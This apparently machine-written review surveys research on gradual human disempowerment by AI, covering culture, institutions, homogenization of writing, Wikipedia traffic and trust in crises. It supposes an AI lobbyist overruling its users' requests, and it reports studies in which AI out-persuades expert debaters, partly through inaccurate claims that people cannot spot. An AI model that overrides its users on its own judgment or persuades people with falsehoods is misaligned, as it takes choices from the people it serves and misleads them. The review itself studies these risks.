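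Using one part of society to protect another can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This would solve the immediate problem of poverty, but a nurse who could once have put pressure on the government by striking would now depend on it for her rent. If the government also regulated AI-made culture to protect citizens from manipulation, it would gain power over what they read. Kulveit and colleagues think a remedy for one area has to take account of the others, though they do not conclude that governments should do nothing.

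*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), a workshop paper that builds on their work, treats culture as most important. Sahoo uses "memetic capture" to mean that AI systems gradually displace people from making, selecting, passing on and arguing about culture, until culture no longer serves people and they cannot recognise what has happened. Sahoo reasons that people notice when they lose a job or when their vote stops mattering, but may not notice a change in their own values, because they would judge the change by their new values. Damaged culture would then lead to bad politics, which would lead to weak regulation and so to more AI in culture.

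Sahoo's most useful addition is the idea of participation displacement. Kulveit and colleagues had already noted the spread of AI companions and tutors, but Sahoo explains more fully why these might matter more than AI-made films. People work out what they believe by talking to others, and a teenager who discusses every quarrel and ambition with a chatbot does less of this with the people in her life.

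Sahoo also proposes a way to measure human influence over culture, as a weighted average of four scores between 0 and 1:

C-HII = w_p π_p + w_s π_s + w_r π_r + w_d π_d,

where the weights add up to 1. The production score π_p is the share of people's attention that goes to human-made works, and the selection score π_s is the share of decisions about what to promote that people meaningfully oversee. The participation score π_r is the share of social time that people spend with one another and not with AI. The diversity score π_d compares the variety of AI-made culture with that of human culture. With invented scores of 0.7, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8 and equal weights, the index would be 0.65.

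Such figures could show a trend, but they measure who makes culture, not whether it serves people. The production score would rise if a radio station's human presenters spread hatred, and fall if an AI program taught children a dying language. The diversity score would also stay high if human and AI-made culture narrowed together, although Sahoo recognises that the human baseline may need adjusting.

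Sahoo's larger claims have little support. Kulveit and colleagues describe three systems that influence one another and do not say that culture must come first, so job losses could just as well start the process. The claim that cultural loss conceals itself is hard to test, because a lack of complaints would count as evidence for it. People do complain about cultural change, as the long argument over social media shows. Sahoo writes that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics, shifted elections and eroded trust, but cites works from 2014, which predate most of the decade in question. One of the paper's formal results is that a new type of AI application causes no cultural disempowerment while regulators keep it off the market, which is true by definition.

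### Slow erosion and sudden collapse

In 2024 the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished between decisive and accumulative existential risks from AI. A decisive risk comes from a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms, which weaken a society until some trigger causes a collapse it cannot recover from. Kulveit and colleagues discuss her hypothesis as related work and quote her comparison with a frog in slowly heating water.

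Suppose a country suffers ten years of repeated cyberattacks on its banks, many faked official announcements, and the loss of experienced staff from its ministries. It survives each of these. An epidemic then breaks out that the country could once have handled, but now it has no money in reserve, people ignore health warnings, and nobody left in its ministries knows how to organise a quarantine. An analyst who had assessed each harm separately might have rated none of them existential.

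Gradual disempowerment is as slow as accumulative risk but does not have to end in a collapse. Hospitals and power stations could run better than ever while people lost control of them. A society facing accumulative risk gains directly from repairing the damage between shocks, but resilience may not help against disempowerment, since a highly automated state could recover from every disaster and still ignore its citizens.

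### Institutions that decay from within

Kulveit and colleagues worry about institutions that no longer need people. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, a law article revised in 2026, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that AI can also ruin institutions where people keep their jobs. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", meaning the rule of law, universities, the free press and democratic life.

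Hartzog and Silbey use "institution" to mean the shared norms and values that guide a whole field, such as journalism. A newspaper is an organisation within that field. Newspapers check facts and print corrections because journalism is committed to truth, and a newspaper that stops doing so loses legitimacy. Institutions also need a hierarchy in which someone is answerable for each decision, expertise that older members pass on to younger ones, and enough independence to resist outside pressure. On this definition, journalism could disappear from a city even if a donor kept all its newspapers open.

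Their argument then relies on "affordances", the uses that an object's design encourages. A mug's design encourages people to lift it to their mouths, and they argue that AI systems encourage people to hand over thinking, decisions and relationships. A court can illustrate the three kinds of damage they expect.

The first is to expertise. A young clerk who lets an AI system write all her memos may never learn to recognise a weak argument, and in twenty years the court may have no senior judge who can check the system. The second is to decision-making. If the system also drafts the ruling, colleagues lose chances to object, and the losing party may get a ruling that nobody can really explain. The third is to human ties. Clerks who ask a chatbot instead of one another lose the arguments and friendships that would have led them to share the court's purpose.

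None of this requires a malfunction or a malicious user. *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026) introduces an interview with the two lawyers by reporting their view that AI is mostly working as intended when it does this damage. If they are right, the harm could begin long before AI can replace most workers.

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, suggests that Hartzog and Silbey measure AI against institutions as they ought to work. He does so in the abstract of his response, which appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* Real courts are slow, and many people cannot afford a lawyer. For a tenant facing eviction, the alternative to an imperfect AI adviser may be no adviser at all. Perlman is not a neutral observer, since Suffolk has adopted AI enthusiastically, but he makes a good point. Hartzog and Silbey admit that institutions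 were already fragile, but to claim that AI makes them worse, they need to compare the result with how institutions would have fared without it.

Paul Horwitz, a legal scholar who reviewed the article favourably for the legal scholarship website Jotwell, also thinks the decline began before AI. His example is a staff revolt at the *New York Times* in 2020, when reporters attacked the opinion editor, who ran a separate department, and the publisher gave way. Horwitz thinks this showed that people inside institutions had already stopped respecting roles and hierarchy. He compares AI to fuel on a house that is already burning. If so, keeping AI out of an institution might slow its decline but would not stop it.

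Other responses concern how far the argument reaches. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the article but wants "generative" in its title, since the criticism fits current approaches and not every possible AI. Hartzog and Silbey limit their claim to current systems, but they include predictive tools such as facial recognition. *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?* (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026), an interview, discusses the gap between the sweeping diagnosis and the modest remedies, and the case for AI tools built for a particular institution.

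That case counts against the thesis, because if a court could safely use a tool that searches past judgments and leaves the reasoning to the clerk, the damage comes from particular designs and rules, which people can change. Hartzog and Silbey expect safeguards to weaken when staff are short of time and companies are chasing profits. This fear is reasonable, but it is about incentives and doesn't show that destruction is built into the technology. They identify plausible ways for AI to damage institutions but don't establish that the damage will usually exceed the benefits.

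### When every part works and the whole does not

Großmann gives a more general reason why obedient AI systems could produce a bad result. He argues that alignment does not "compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems is not necessarily aligned as a group. One of his examples is software that sends police patrols to districts with a lot of recorded crime. More officers in a district record more crime there, so the software sends even more officers. The software is following its instructions throughout, and the cycle can continue even if every officer records crime accurately.

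Großmann also cites experiments with groups of AI agents. In one, pressure to conform drove a population of agents towards the opposite of the position each would have taken by default. In another, organisations of several agents achieved business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He acknowledges that none of these studies established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The studies show that good behaviour in individual systems may not be enough, but they cannot show what perfectly aligned systems would do together.

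He also claims that human values are not a single fixed target for alignment, and that no general method can guarantee that a complex system will meet even a clear target in every situation. The mathematical results behind the second claim concern the worst case, so success on narrow tasks is still possible. The first claim bears more directly on culture, because AI systems may change the values people later use to judge them. A company could train a chatbot on what users approve of today, and using it daily could change what they approve of next year. Each new version would satisfy its users, though nobody would have decided where the process should lead.

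Someone might answer that alignment is supposed to prevent catastrophes, not every social harm. Großmann replies that nobody can reliably tell in advance which small harms will grow into catastrophes. This is a fair reason to watch for such harms after companies release their systems, but it does little to help a funder choose among them.

### Is this just alignment under another name?

If AI systems were aligned in a broad enough sense, gradual disempowerment could not happen. Kulveit and colleagues themselves define alignment as how well a system satisfies what humans want, and they apply the term to economies and states as well as AI. By that definition, a society that neglects its people is misaligned, and preventing disempowerment is alignment work.

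Part of this disagreement is only about what the word "alignment" covers. Even if the problem is called alignment, the people who train AI models to follow instructions may not be working on it, and they may not know how to reform a tax system. Großmann adds that if any bad outcome counts as misalignment, the term explains nothing, because people could apply it to any failure after the fact.

A practical version of the objection is that developers could build AI systems that protect humanity's long-term influence even when their users ask for something else. An AI lobbyist, for example, might refuse to help a company weaken the right to vote. That could prevent some of the worst cases. But a system that refused every request that might reduce human influence would constantly overrule people, including the parents who like the lullaby app. Someone would have to decide which choices it may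 overrule, and that decision is political. Even with broader alignment, people would therefore still need institutions in which to settle such questions.

### Could AI assistants warn people in time?

If AI systems reliably did what people wanted, people could ask them whether they were losing control and what to do about it. This is probably the best objection to the argument, because earlier generations had no such adviser. Kulveit and colleagues accept part of it, since their proposals include AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with fast-moving competition.

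Knowing about the danger may still not be enough to prevent it. In an invented example, ten publishers each earn 10 a year with human editors. If one switches to AI editors on its own, it earns 14 and takes business from the others. If all ten switch, each earns only 7, and any publisher that went back to human editors would earn even less. All ten would prefer that nobody switched, but each gains by switching first, and this would still be true if an AI assistant explained it to them.

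A contract could change that outcome. If the publishers agreed that anyone who switched must pay a penalty of 5, a publisher that switched alone would get only 14 − 5 = 9, and all ten would do better to keep their editors. AI assistants could make such agreements much easier to reach by finding partners, drafting terms and checking that everyone complied. Kulveit and colleagues have not shown that such cooperation would fail.

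They do give reasons why it might. An eleventh publisher in another country could stay outside the contract and take the business. Companies that profit from replacing people would also have capable assistants, and more money to spend on lobbying. People would have less bargaining power as their work became less valuable, so assistants would help most if people used them early. And an assistant that followed its user's present wishes might not warn the user if those wishes slowly changed. Which side is right depends on how soon people act and who controls the best systems, and neither theory nor present evidence settles that.

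### Have institutions not survived worse?

Jotwell's reviewer draws a comparison with newspapers that replaced typewriters and typesetting machines with computers. Journalism survived and benefited, but the typesetters lost their trade, and their strike against the new machines helped close four newspapers. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* places AI models among earlier cultural and social technologies, many of which transformed societies for good and ill, and suggests that the history of those technologies is a better guide than speculation about superintelligent agents.

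Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone has to know which sum to do. If AI can do both, the history of earlier technologies is a weaker guide. The argument therefore depends on whether AI will become a better substitute for people in nearly all work, including judging and deciding. Someone who expects people to remain necessary for much of that work has good reason to reject the strongest form of the argument.

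An institution can also survive without serving its purpose. Munger, in *Saving Academics from Themselves*, predicts that the university will survive AI but warns that we may not like what it becomes. A university could still award degrees after its staff and students had stopped thinking for themselves.

### Law, technical work or support for culture

Gradual disempowerment is a stronger reason than most AI risks to think that institutions provide protection that alignment and compute work cannot, because the harm could remain even if every system obeyed its user and every chip were secure. It does not show that museums, theatres or libraries can provide that protection.

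Most of the remedies that Kulveit and colleagues suggest involve law or research. They propose measuring how much influence people have lost, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue and using part of it to subsidise human participation in important sectors. They also want faster and more representative democratic procedures, and research into how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems working in human interests. They also suggest cultural norms that support human influence and oppose AI that is too autonomous or not accountable enough, but they expect measures that only limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

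Sahoo takes culture more seriously but also relies on regulation. Under Sahoo's plan, assemblies of citizens chosen by lot would make binding rules on how companies may use AI in culture, and new types of application would need permission before release. Companies would have to share licensing revenue with human creators. This plan carries the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a public body that decides which cultural products are acceptable has power over what citizens think. Sahoo recognises that organised interests could capture the assemblies, and that a community might freely choose more AI in its culture.

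Hartzog and Silbey's general suggestions, which Horwitz finds generic, include reducing inequality and acting locally. Requiring a judge to give her own reasons for a ruling would address Hartzog and Silbey's worry about courts more directly than a grant to a cultural organisation could.

Support for culture would have to do something that these laws cannot. A school or local newspaper might keep people practised in judging and arguing for themselves, and an archive might let them compare their values with those of earlier generations. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions serve people because they need people, it matters who funds an institution. A newspaper funded by subscriptions still has to satisfy its readers, whereas a theatre funded by grants from AI profits has to satisfy whoever awards the grants.

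## What has been measured of AI's effects on culture, news and shared knowledge?

If people are beginning to lose control of culture to AI, some early signs should be measurable. Stories might grow more alike, fewer people might visit the sources that everyone relies on for facts, and AI systems might become better than people at changing minds. Researchers have looked for each of these signs and for benefits. They have found real effects, but many are modest, and a few disappeared when measured more carefully.

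### How researchers compare texts

In an influential early experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had people write short stories with or without ideas from a language model. The ideas made individual stories better but also more alike. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) explains this by distinguishing the novelty of a single work from the diversity of a whole collection. If a chatbot suggests a haunted lighthouse to a hundred writers, each may write a more surprising story than they would have alone, but all the stories will have a haunted lighthouse in them.

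*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) reports an experiment with 644 people recruited online, about half of them native English speakers. Each person wrote metaphors for four experiences, including the most boring class they had ever sat through, and briefly explained each one. One group worked alone. A second group first saw five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and could use, change or ignore them. A third group wrote their own metaphors and received AI suggestions only for the explanations.

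To compare the metaphors, Dong and Yakura used a program that turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Texts with similar meanings should lie in similar directions. For each metaphor, they averaged the embeddings of all the other metaphors that the same group had written about the same experience. They then calculated the cosine similarity,

s = (x · m) / (|x| |m|),

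where x is the metaphor's embedding and m is the average of the others. The result depends on the angle between the two. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, so a high average score means that the group's metaphors are alike.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Three writers compare the boring class to a cancelled flight (1, 0), a queue at the bank (0.8, 0.6) and drying paint (0.6, 0.8). Each is scored by its similarity to the average of the other two. For the flight, that average is (0.7, 0.7) and the score is 0.7 / 0.99 = 0.71. The queue scores 0.98 and the paint 0.82, so the average score is 0.84. If the first writer replaces the flight with a chatbot's suggestion of a queue at the bank, the average score rises to 0.98.

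In the real experiment, average similarity rose from 0.421 without AI to 0.457 with AI ideas for native speakers, and from 0.398 to 0.451 for the other writers. When AI helped only with the explanations, the averages were 0.426 for native speakers and 0.409 for the others, too close to the figures without AI to show an effect. However, when Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the comparison, this group's texts were also more alike than those of people who had worked alone. The AI suggestions had led them to express their ideas in similar ways, though the ideas themselves remained varied.

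People who took ideas from AI still wrote much more varied metaphors than AI did by itself. Dong and Yakura also had three AI models write metaphors while playing the part of each participant. Even the most varied of these three collections scored 0.102 higher on similarity than the metaphors people wrote with AI ideas, nearly three times the 0.036 rise that the suggestions produced among native speakers. The experiment covers only one very short task, with suggestions from a 2024 model, and the paper is a preprint that has not yet been formally peer reviewed.

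### Similar wording and similar ideas

In *Generative AI and Creativity*, Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) reviewed 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found that people who work with AI produce a less diverse set of ideas. The reduction was 0.86 standard deviations, which researchers usually call large.

Many experiments give people one kind of AI help and little reason to be original. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) tried to make the situation more realistic. They asked 200 people to write short stories and 400 to write sales pitches for a digital camera. Half could use a chatbot however they liked. They also offered half of the writers a bonus for originality and the other half one for technical quality.

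Texts by people with the chatbot were more alike than texts by people without it on 19 of 28 comparisons. But the chatbot's first drafts, many of which opened with a narrator waking up, were on average 43% more similar to one another than the texts people submitted, so writers had edited out a good deal of the sameness. In the camera experiment, the originality bonus made the AI-assisted pitches more varied on six of seven measures, though still less varied than pitches by people without AI. The result of the smaller story experiment was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

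These writers still controlled their own texts. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that most research has studied this arrangement, in which AI makes suggestions to a person. That research may be a poor guide to work that AI does mostly by itself.

Computer code makes it easier to tell wording from ideas. Programmers often have to pick an arbitrary number, called a seed, so that others can repeat their results. Many have long picked 42, a joke from a comic novel. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examined 61,565 submissions to data-problem contests on the website Kaggle. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, about 42% of submissions with a seed used the number 42. By May 2026, 92% did. Variable names and other routine parts of the code also became more alike, but Burtch found no such trend in contestants' methods for solving the problems.

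His explanation is that people specify what they care about and leave the rest to the AI system. A contestant chooses the method but does not mention the seed, so the system picks its usual one. This fits the metaphor experiment, in which people who supplied their own ideas kept them varied. It also suggests that convergence could spread to ideas once people care less about them or trust the system to choose. Kaggle rewards anyone who finds a better method than the other contestants, so variety is more likely to survive there than in many other settings.

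Sourati and colleagues analyzed 880,000 texts. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), they concluded that AI makes writing simpler and more uniform but leaves its core content alone. The evidence on visual art is mixed. Burtch describes research by Zhou and Lee which found that AI reduced some kinds of variety on a large digital art platform and increased others.

Groups that mix people and AI systems do not always lose variety. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) followed three networks, one human-only, one AI-only and one mixed, as they produced stories over many rounds. The AI-only network's stories were the most diverse at first but became less diverse over time. The mixed network's stories started about as diverse as the human-only network's and ended as the most diverse of the three.

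Less variety is not necessarily a loss. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) reports that in a game where players tried to find a target word, 86% of guesses were unique when people played alone, 58% in mixed groups and 37% when only AI systems played. Some groups probably repeated themselves more because they were getting closer to the word. That does not explain the repetition in the AI-only groups, which kept repeating themselves while scoring badly.

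### Effects that shrank on closer inspection

It is harder to tell whether culture outside experiments has become more uniform. A study by Liu concluded that conservatives on Reddit, a discussion website, began to write more alike after ChatGPT appeared, while liberals changed much less. Liu and Shu (2026) later reanalyzed the same 6.06 million comments in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* and found that the study's similarity score mostly reflected comment length.

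Liu and Shu showed this by comparing only the first ten words of 20,000 long comments, then the first 150. The similarity score rose from 0.904 to 0.968, although the writers and topics were the same. That rise was eight times the effect in the earlier study. The conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking, which looked like a change in what people were saying. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81% of the supposed difference between conservatives and liberals remained. The difference disappeared once they corrected for length.

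The same thing happened with 575,000 answers on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Answers on two large technical sites became longer after ChatGPT's release, and this alone made them seem to converge. Liu and Shu have shown that a popular way of detecting AI's effect on online writing can show an effect where there is none. They have not shown that AI had no effect, because they looked at just two platforms and chose their corrections after discovering the problem.

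Randomised experiments are much less prone to this error, because the groups write at the same time and on the same task. Liu and Shu reanalysed the stories from Doshi and Hauser's experiment with three embedding programs and found the original effect with all three. One common correction reversed the effect, but they traced the reversal to a flaw in the correction. Experiments therefore provide good evidence that AI ideas make people's writing more alike, but the evidence that the internet as a whole has become more uniform is much weaker.

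The evidence for a well-known claim that AI models give similar answers also turned out to be weaker than it looked. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models, 50 times each, to write a metaphor involving time. They reported that the answers formed two main groups, in which time was a river or a weaver, and described the models as an "Artificial Hivemind". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, gave a nearly identical request to 15 newer models. Time was a river in about 80% of the answers, but the others included many rarer comparisons, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle.

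Answers are still very repetitive if four in five mention a river. Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious criticism is that Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Any two answers to the same question will share some words and structure. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% exceeded the similarity threshold that Jiang and colleagues used. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded it two to three times as often, so this overlap doesn't explain all of the similarity, but Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a hivemind is unproven.

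*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with stories that people had posted on a Reddit writing forum, using both human judges and automatic methods. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones. Telling the models what to avoid, or making their output more random, did little to help. Schaeffer and colleagues, however, got more varied metaphors by changing the instructions, so it remains unclear how easily users can fix the problem.

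### Visits to Wikipedia and other sources

Search engines used to send people to the pages that answered their questions. In May 2024, Google began showing American users AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries above the links. Publishers say these summaries take away their readers, while Google says the summaries send people to useful pages.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates how AI Overviews, Google's search summaries, affected visits to Wikipedia, which publishes how many visits each article gets from search engines. The study compares about 500,000 English articles with their German versions, because Google did not make AI Overviews standard in the European Union until 2025. The average English article received 4,222 visits a month from search engines before the launch and 3,559 in the eight months from the launch, a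 fall of 15.7%. Visits to the German articles fell by 10.8%, from 624 to 557. If the English articles had declined only as much as the German ones, they would have received about 3,764 visits a month. The actual figure was 5.45% lower than that, and a comparison with French articles gave 4.82%.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million visits a month. The effect on people who saw Google's summaries was probably larger than 5%, because only about 40% of the site's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed summaries for only some searches. The estimate assumes that English and German readership would otherwise have moved together. The result holds if the two drifted apart by up to 40% of the largest monthly change before Google launched the summaries, but a larger drift could account for it.

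Someone who wants the height of a mountain may get it faster from the summary than from Wikipedia. But fewer visits could harm Wikipedia itself, because volunteers write it, and earlier research suggests that they contribute more when more people read their work. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues (2025) found some sign of this. After ChatGPT appeared, new and popular articles that resembled its answers lost more readers and edits than articles that did not. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan consider the evidence on editing weaker than the evidence on reading. They also cite research that found fewer questions and less participation on Stack Overflow, where programmers help one another.

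Many news sites have more to lose than Wikipedia, because they make money by showing visitors advertising or selling them subscriptions. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe a two-week experiment by Agarwal and Sen with 1,000 users, in which AI Overviews substantially reduced clicks on ordinary search results. The reduction was considerably larger than the one at Wikipedia, though the users had volunteered and were more active than most. Spanish newspapers had earlier lost readers when Google News closed in Spain, which suggests that its links had been helping them. A summary can instead reduce visits, because people can read it in place of the article.

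Some sources may gain from AI summaries. Reddit has a data-sharing agreement with Google, whose summaries often link to it, and Zhang and colleagues found that AI Overviews increased comments there. Website figures are also a poor guide to AI's effects on libraries and archives, because people who stop clicking on Wikipedia may still borrow novels, and search engines cannot summarise letters that nobody has digitised.

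### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with either an AI system or a person, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

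The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. Coaching the debaters by showing them what the AI would have said in their place did not significantly improve their results.

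AI seems to have been more persuasive than the coached debaters largely because it wrote more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinion moved, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones. People were also very poor at telling when their partner had made something up.

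The fourth experiment used real money. Each person had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, people gave about 21p more after talking to AI and about 7p more after talking to a canvasser. AI's effect was more than three times as large, but the sum at stake was small.

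The effects mostly faded, though a single conversation with AI can still have a small effect months later. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who rated their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversation, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

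Elections differ from these experiments. The participants were volunteers, paid about £12 an hour, whose conversations about politics typically lasted 14 minutes, whereas a voter can delete a campaign's message right away. They also didn't hear a reply from the other side the next day. The human persuaders were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI may have less of an advantage over someone the listener already knows and trusts. They cite other research in which AI shifted voters' stated preferences, but people don't always vote the way they say they will. But people may talk to chatbots about politics many times before an election, and studying one conversation can't show whether the effects of many would add up.

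### Agreement, false beliefs and access

The same abilities can be useful. The Habermas Machine, an AI system from Google DeepMind, reads what members of a group think about an issue and drafts a statement that they might all accept. The members criticise the draft, and the system revises it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that in a British trial the system helped people find common ground better than human mediators did, and that groups were less divided afterwards. However, its revised statements tended to give minority views too much weight.

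The trial measured agreement, but a group can agree on something false or unwise. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that such systems can handle thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. A town council could probably use one to hear from more residents, but only those who have time to take part.

AI can also correct false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, which found that conversations with AI lastingly reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and a 2026 study by Costello and colleagues, which found that AI can also persuade people to believe such theories. Whether AI's persuasiveness is beneficial therefore depends largely on who operates the system and what they want people to believe.

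The metaphor experiment offers some evidence that AI can widen access to culture for people who want to create it. Non-native speakers with AI help could work in their own language and have the system translate the result into English, and 84 of 228 did so. Their metaphors were the most varied of those written with AI. Those who came up with their own ideas and used AI only for the explanations received better ratings without making the collection more uniform. Dong and Yakura registered this comparison in advance as exploratory and call the evidence suggestive rather than definitive. The experiment does not show whether AI brings more people to books, concerts or museums.

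### How far this is from losing control

The measured effects fall far short of gradual disempowerment, in which people could not regain their influence. Writers could ignore the AI's suggestions, and offering a bonus for originality or changing the order of work restored some or most of the lost variety. Wikipedia lost about a twentieth of its search visits in English, but it remains one of the most visited websites in the world. Several months after people debated the AI systems that beat champion debaters, the effect on their opinions was only about two points.

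These results do not refute the theory, which is about the effects of more capable systems over decades. A half-hour experiment cannot detect a change that takes a generation, and small effects may accumulate when millions of people use the same few models every day.

The evidence so far matches the theory most closely on people's incentives. In the metaphor experiment, independent judges thought that metaphors written with AI ideas were more fitting and better explained, so each writer had a reason to accept the help that made the whole collection more uniform. But in the camera experiment, people also responded to being paid to be different, so the outcome depends partly on what publishers, schools and audiences reward.

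Cases where people tried to undo a change and failed would be stronger evidence of a loss of control. For example, a newspaper might bring back its human editors and then close because its readers had already gone to rivals run by AI. The studies of writing, search and persuasion did not track any such attempts.

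## Do trust and cultural institutions help societies through crises?

The argument for treating trust and cultural institutions as protection against AI assumes that they help societies through crises in general. Many experts share that assumption. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Institutions Must Lead Now in Building Up Human Resilience*, a chapter of a 2026 collection from Elon University, 41 contributors mostly urge institutions to act before AI becomes too embedded to change. Fernando Barrio, a law lecturer, writes that resilience will depend more on strong legal and civic institutions than on people's individual strengths. These essays are opinions, and researchers have tested the assumption mainly on older kinds of crisis, including a pandemic, a tsunami and a heat wave.

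### Trust and COVID-19

The most ambitious comparison of countries is *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, by Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (*Lancet*, 2022). They estimated how many people caught the virus in each of 177 countries between January 2020 and September 2021. They adjusted these figures for conditions that governments cannot easily change, such as altitude, seasonal weather and national income. Then they checked, one at a time, whether any of 28 other features of a country correlated with its adjusted infection rate.

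Countries where more people said that "most people can be trusted" had fewer infections, and so did countries where more people trusted the government. Trust between people accounted for 16.5% of the variation in infection rates, and trust in government for 7.4%. If the link is causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have reduced infections worldwide by 40.3% (uncertainty range 24.3% to 51.4%). Doing the same for trust in government would have reduced them by 12.9%. Trust had no link with the proportion of infected people who died, so if trust helped, it did so by preventing infections.

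Bollyky and colleagues say their study was not designed to show causes. Because they tested one feature at a time, they could not separate trust from other features that tend to accompany it. Countries with little trust between people also tended to have unequal incomes and corrupt governments, either of which might make people ignore health advice. *Public health factors help explain cross country heterogeneity in excess death* found that trust in hospitals helped to predict deaths, but suggests that this trust may simply be a sign of a robust health system. If so, persuading people to trust bad hospitals without improving those hospitals would not save lives.

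A badly hit country might also have had low trust because of its infections. Some of the surveys that Bollyky and colleagues used date from as late as 2021, and *Social and political trust diverge during a crisis* reports that the same Americans, surveyed repeatedly, lost trust in most institutions as the pandemic went on.

Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, compared deaths in 35 mostly rich countries using measures of trust from before the outbreak. Up to mid-November 2020, countries had about 7.5 fewer deaths per million for each extra percentage point of people who trusted the government. On its own, trust in government accounted for 22% of the differences in deaths between countries. But earlier levels of social trust became less important as the pandemic continued. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* used surveys from 2002 to 2018 and also found lower death rates where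 people had been more trusting. Measuring trust before the pandemic makes it less likely that the deaths caused the distrust, but some third factor could still have caused both.

Most of the research Casey reviews links trust to better outcomes, but some does not. In one study of 107 countries, trust between people was associated with worse outcomes, perhaps because people took fewer precautions around those they trusted. In another, deaths doubled faster where more people belonged to groups and took part in civic life. This complicates the case for libraries and churches as places to meet, since respiratory viruses spread when people meet.

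Bollyky and colleagues also found that standard measures of pandemic preparedness predicted neither infections nor the death rate among the infected. Supporters of trust sometimes conclude that governments have been preparing for the wrong things. However, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* argues that better-prepared countries kept more complete records, which would make them look worse than they were. Bollyky and colleagues used estimates meant to correct for missing cases, so the dispute is partly about how well that correction works.

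### Neighbours in a tsunami

The earthquake and tsunami that hit north-eastern Japan on 11 March 2011 killed more than 18,400 people. In *The physical and social determinants of mortality in the 3.11 tsunami*, Aldrich and Sawada (2015) compared 133 towns, villages and cities, where between zero and 10% of residents died. Death rates depended on the height of the wave, support for the long-ruling party, and social capital, meaning the trust and ties among residents. They used the crime rate as a proxy for social capital, which is an indirect measure of whether neighbours know one another.

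In a study of individual neighbourhoods, Ye and Aldrich (2019) found that social capital was associated with lower death rates only among people over 65. This makes sense if social ties save lives mainly through practical help. An 80-year-old may need a neighbour with a car to reach high ground before a tsunami arrives, while a healthy 30-year-old can run there.

Libraries come into this research with Aldrich (2023), in *How social infrastructure saves lives*. He counted the libraries, parks, community centres and public halls per resident in more than 550 neighbourhoods. Where there were more of them, fewer people over 65 died, even after he allowed for the height of the wave, the height of the seawall, the distance from the sea and several social and economic differences. As a stricter test, he matched 138 neighbourhoods that had an above-average number of such places with similar ones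 that had fewer. The death rate was 1.1 points lower in the better-equipped neighbourhoods, with a standard error of 0.77. The usual 95% range is therefore

−1.1 ± 1.96 × 0.77,

or from 2.6 points lower to 0.4 points higher. Aldrich calls this "reasonable evidence" that such places protect people, but the range includes no effect at all.

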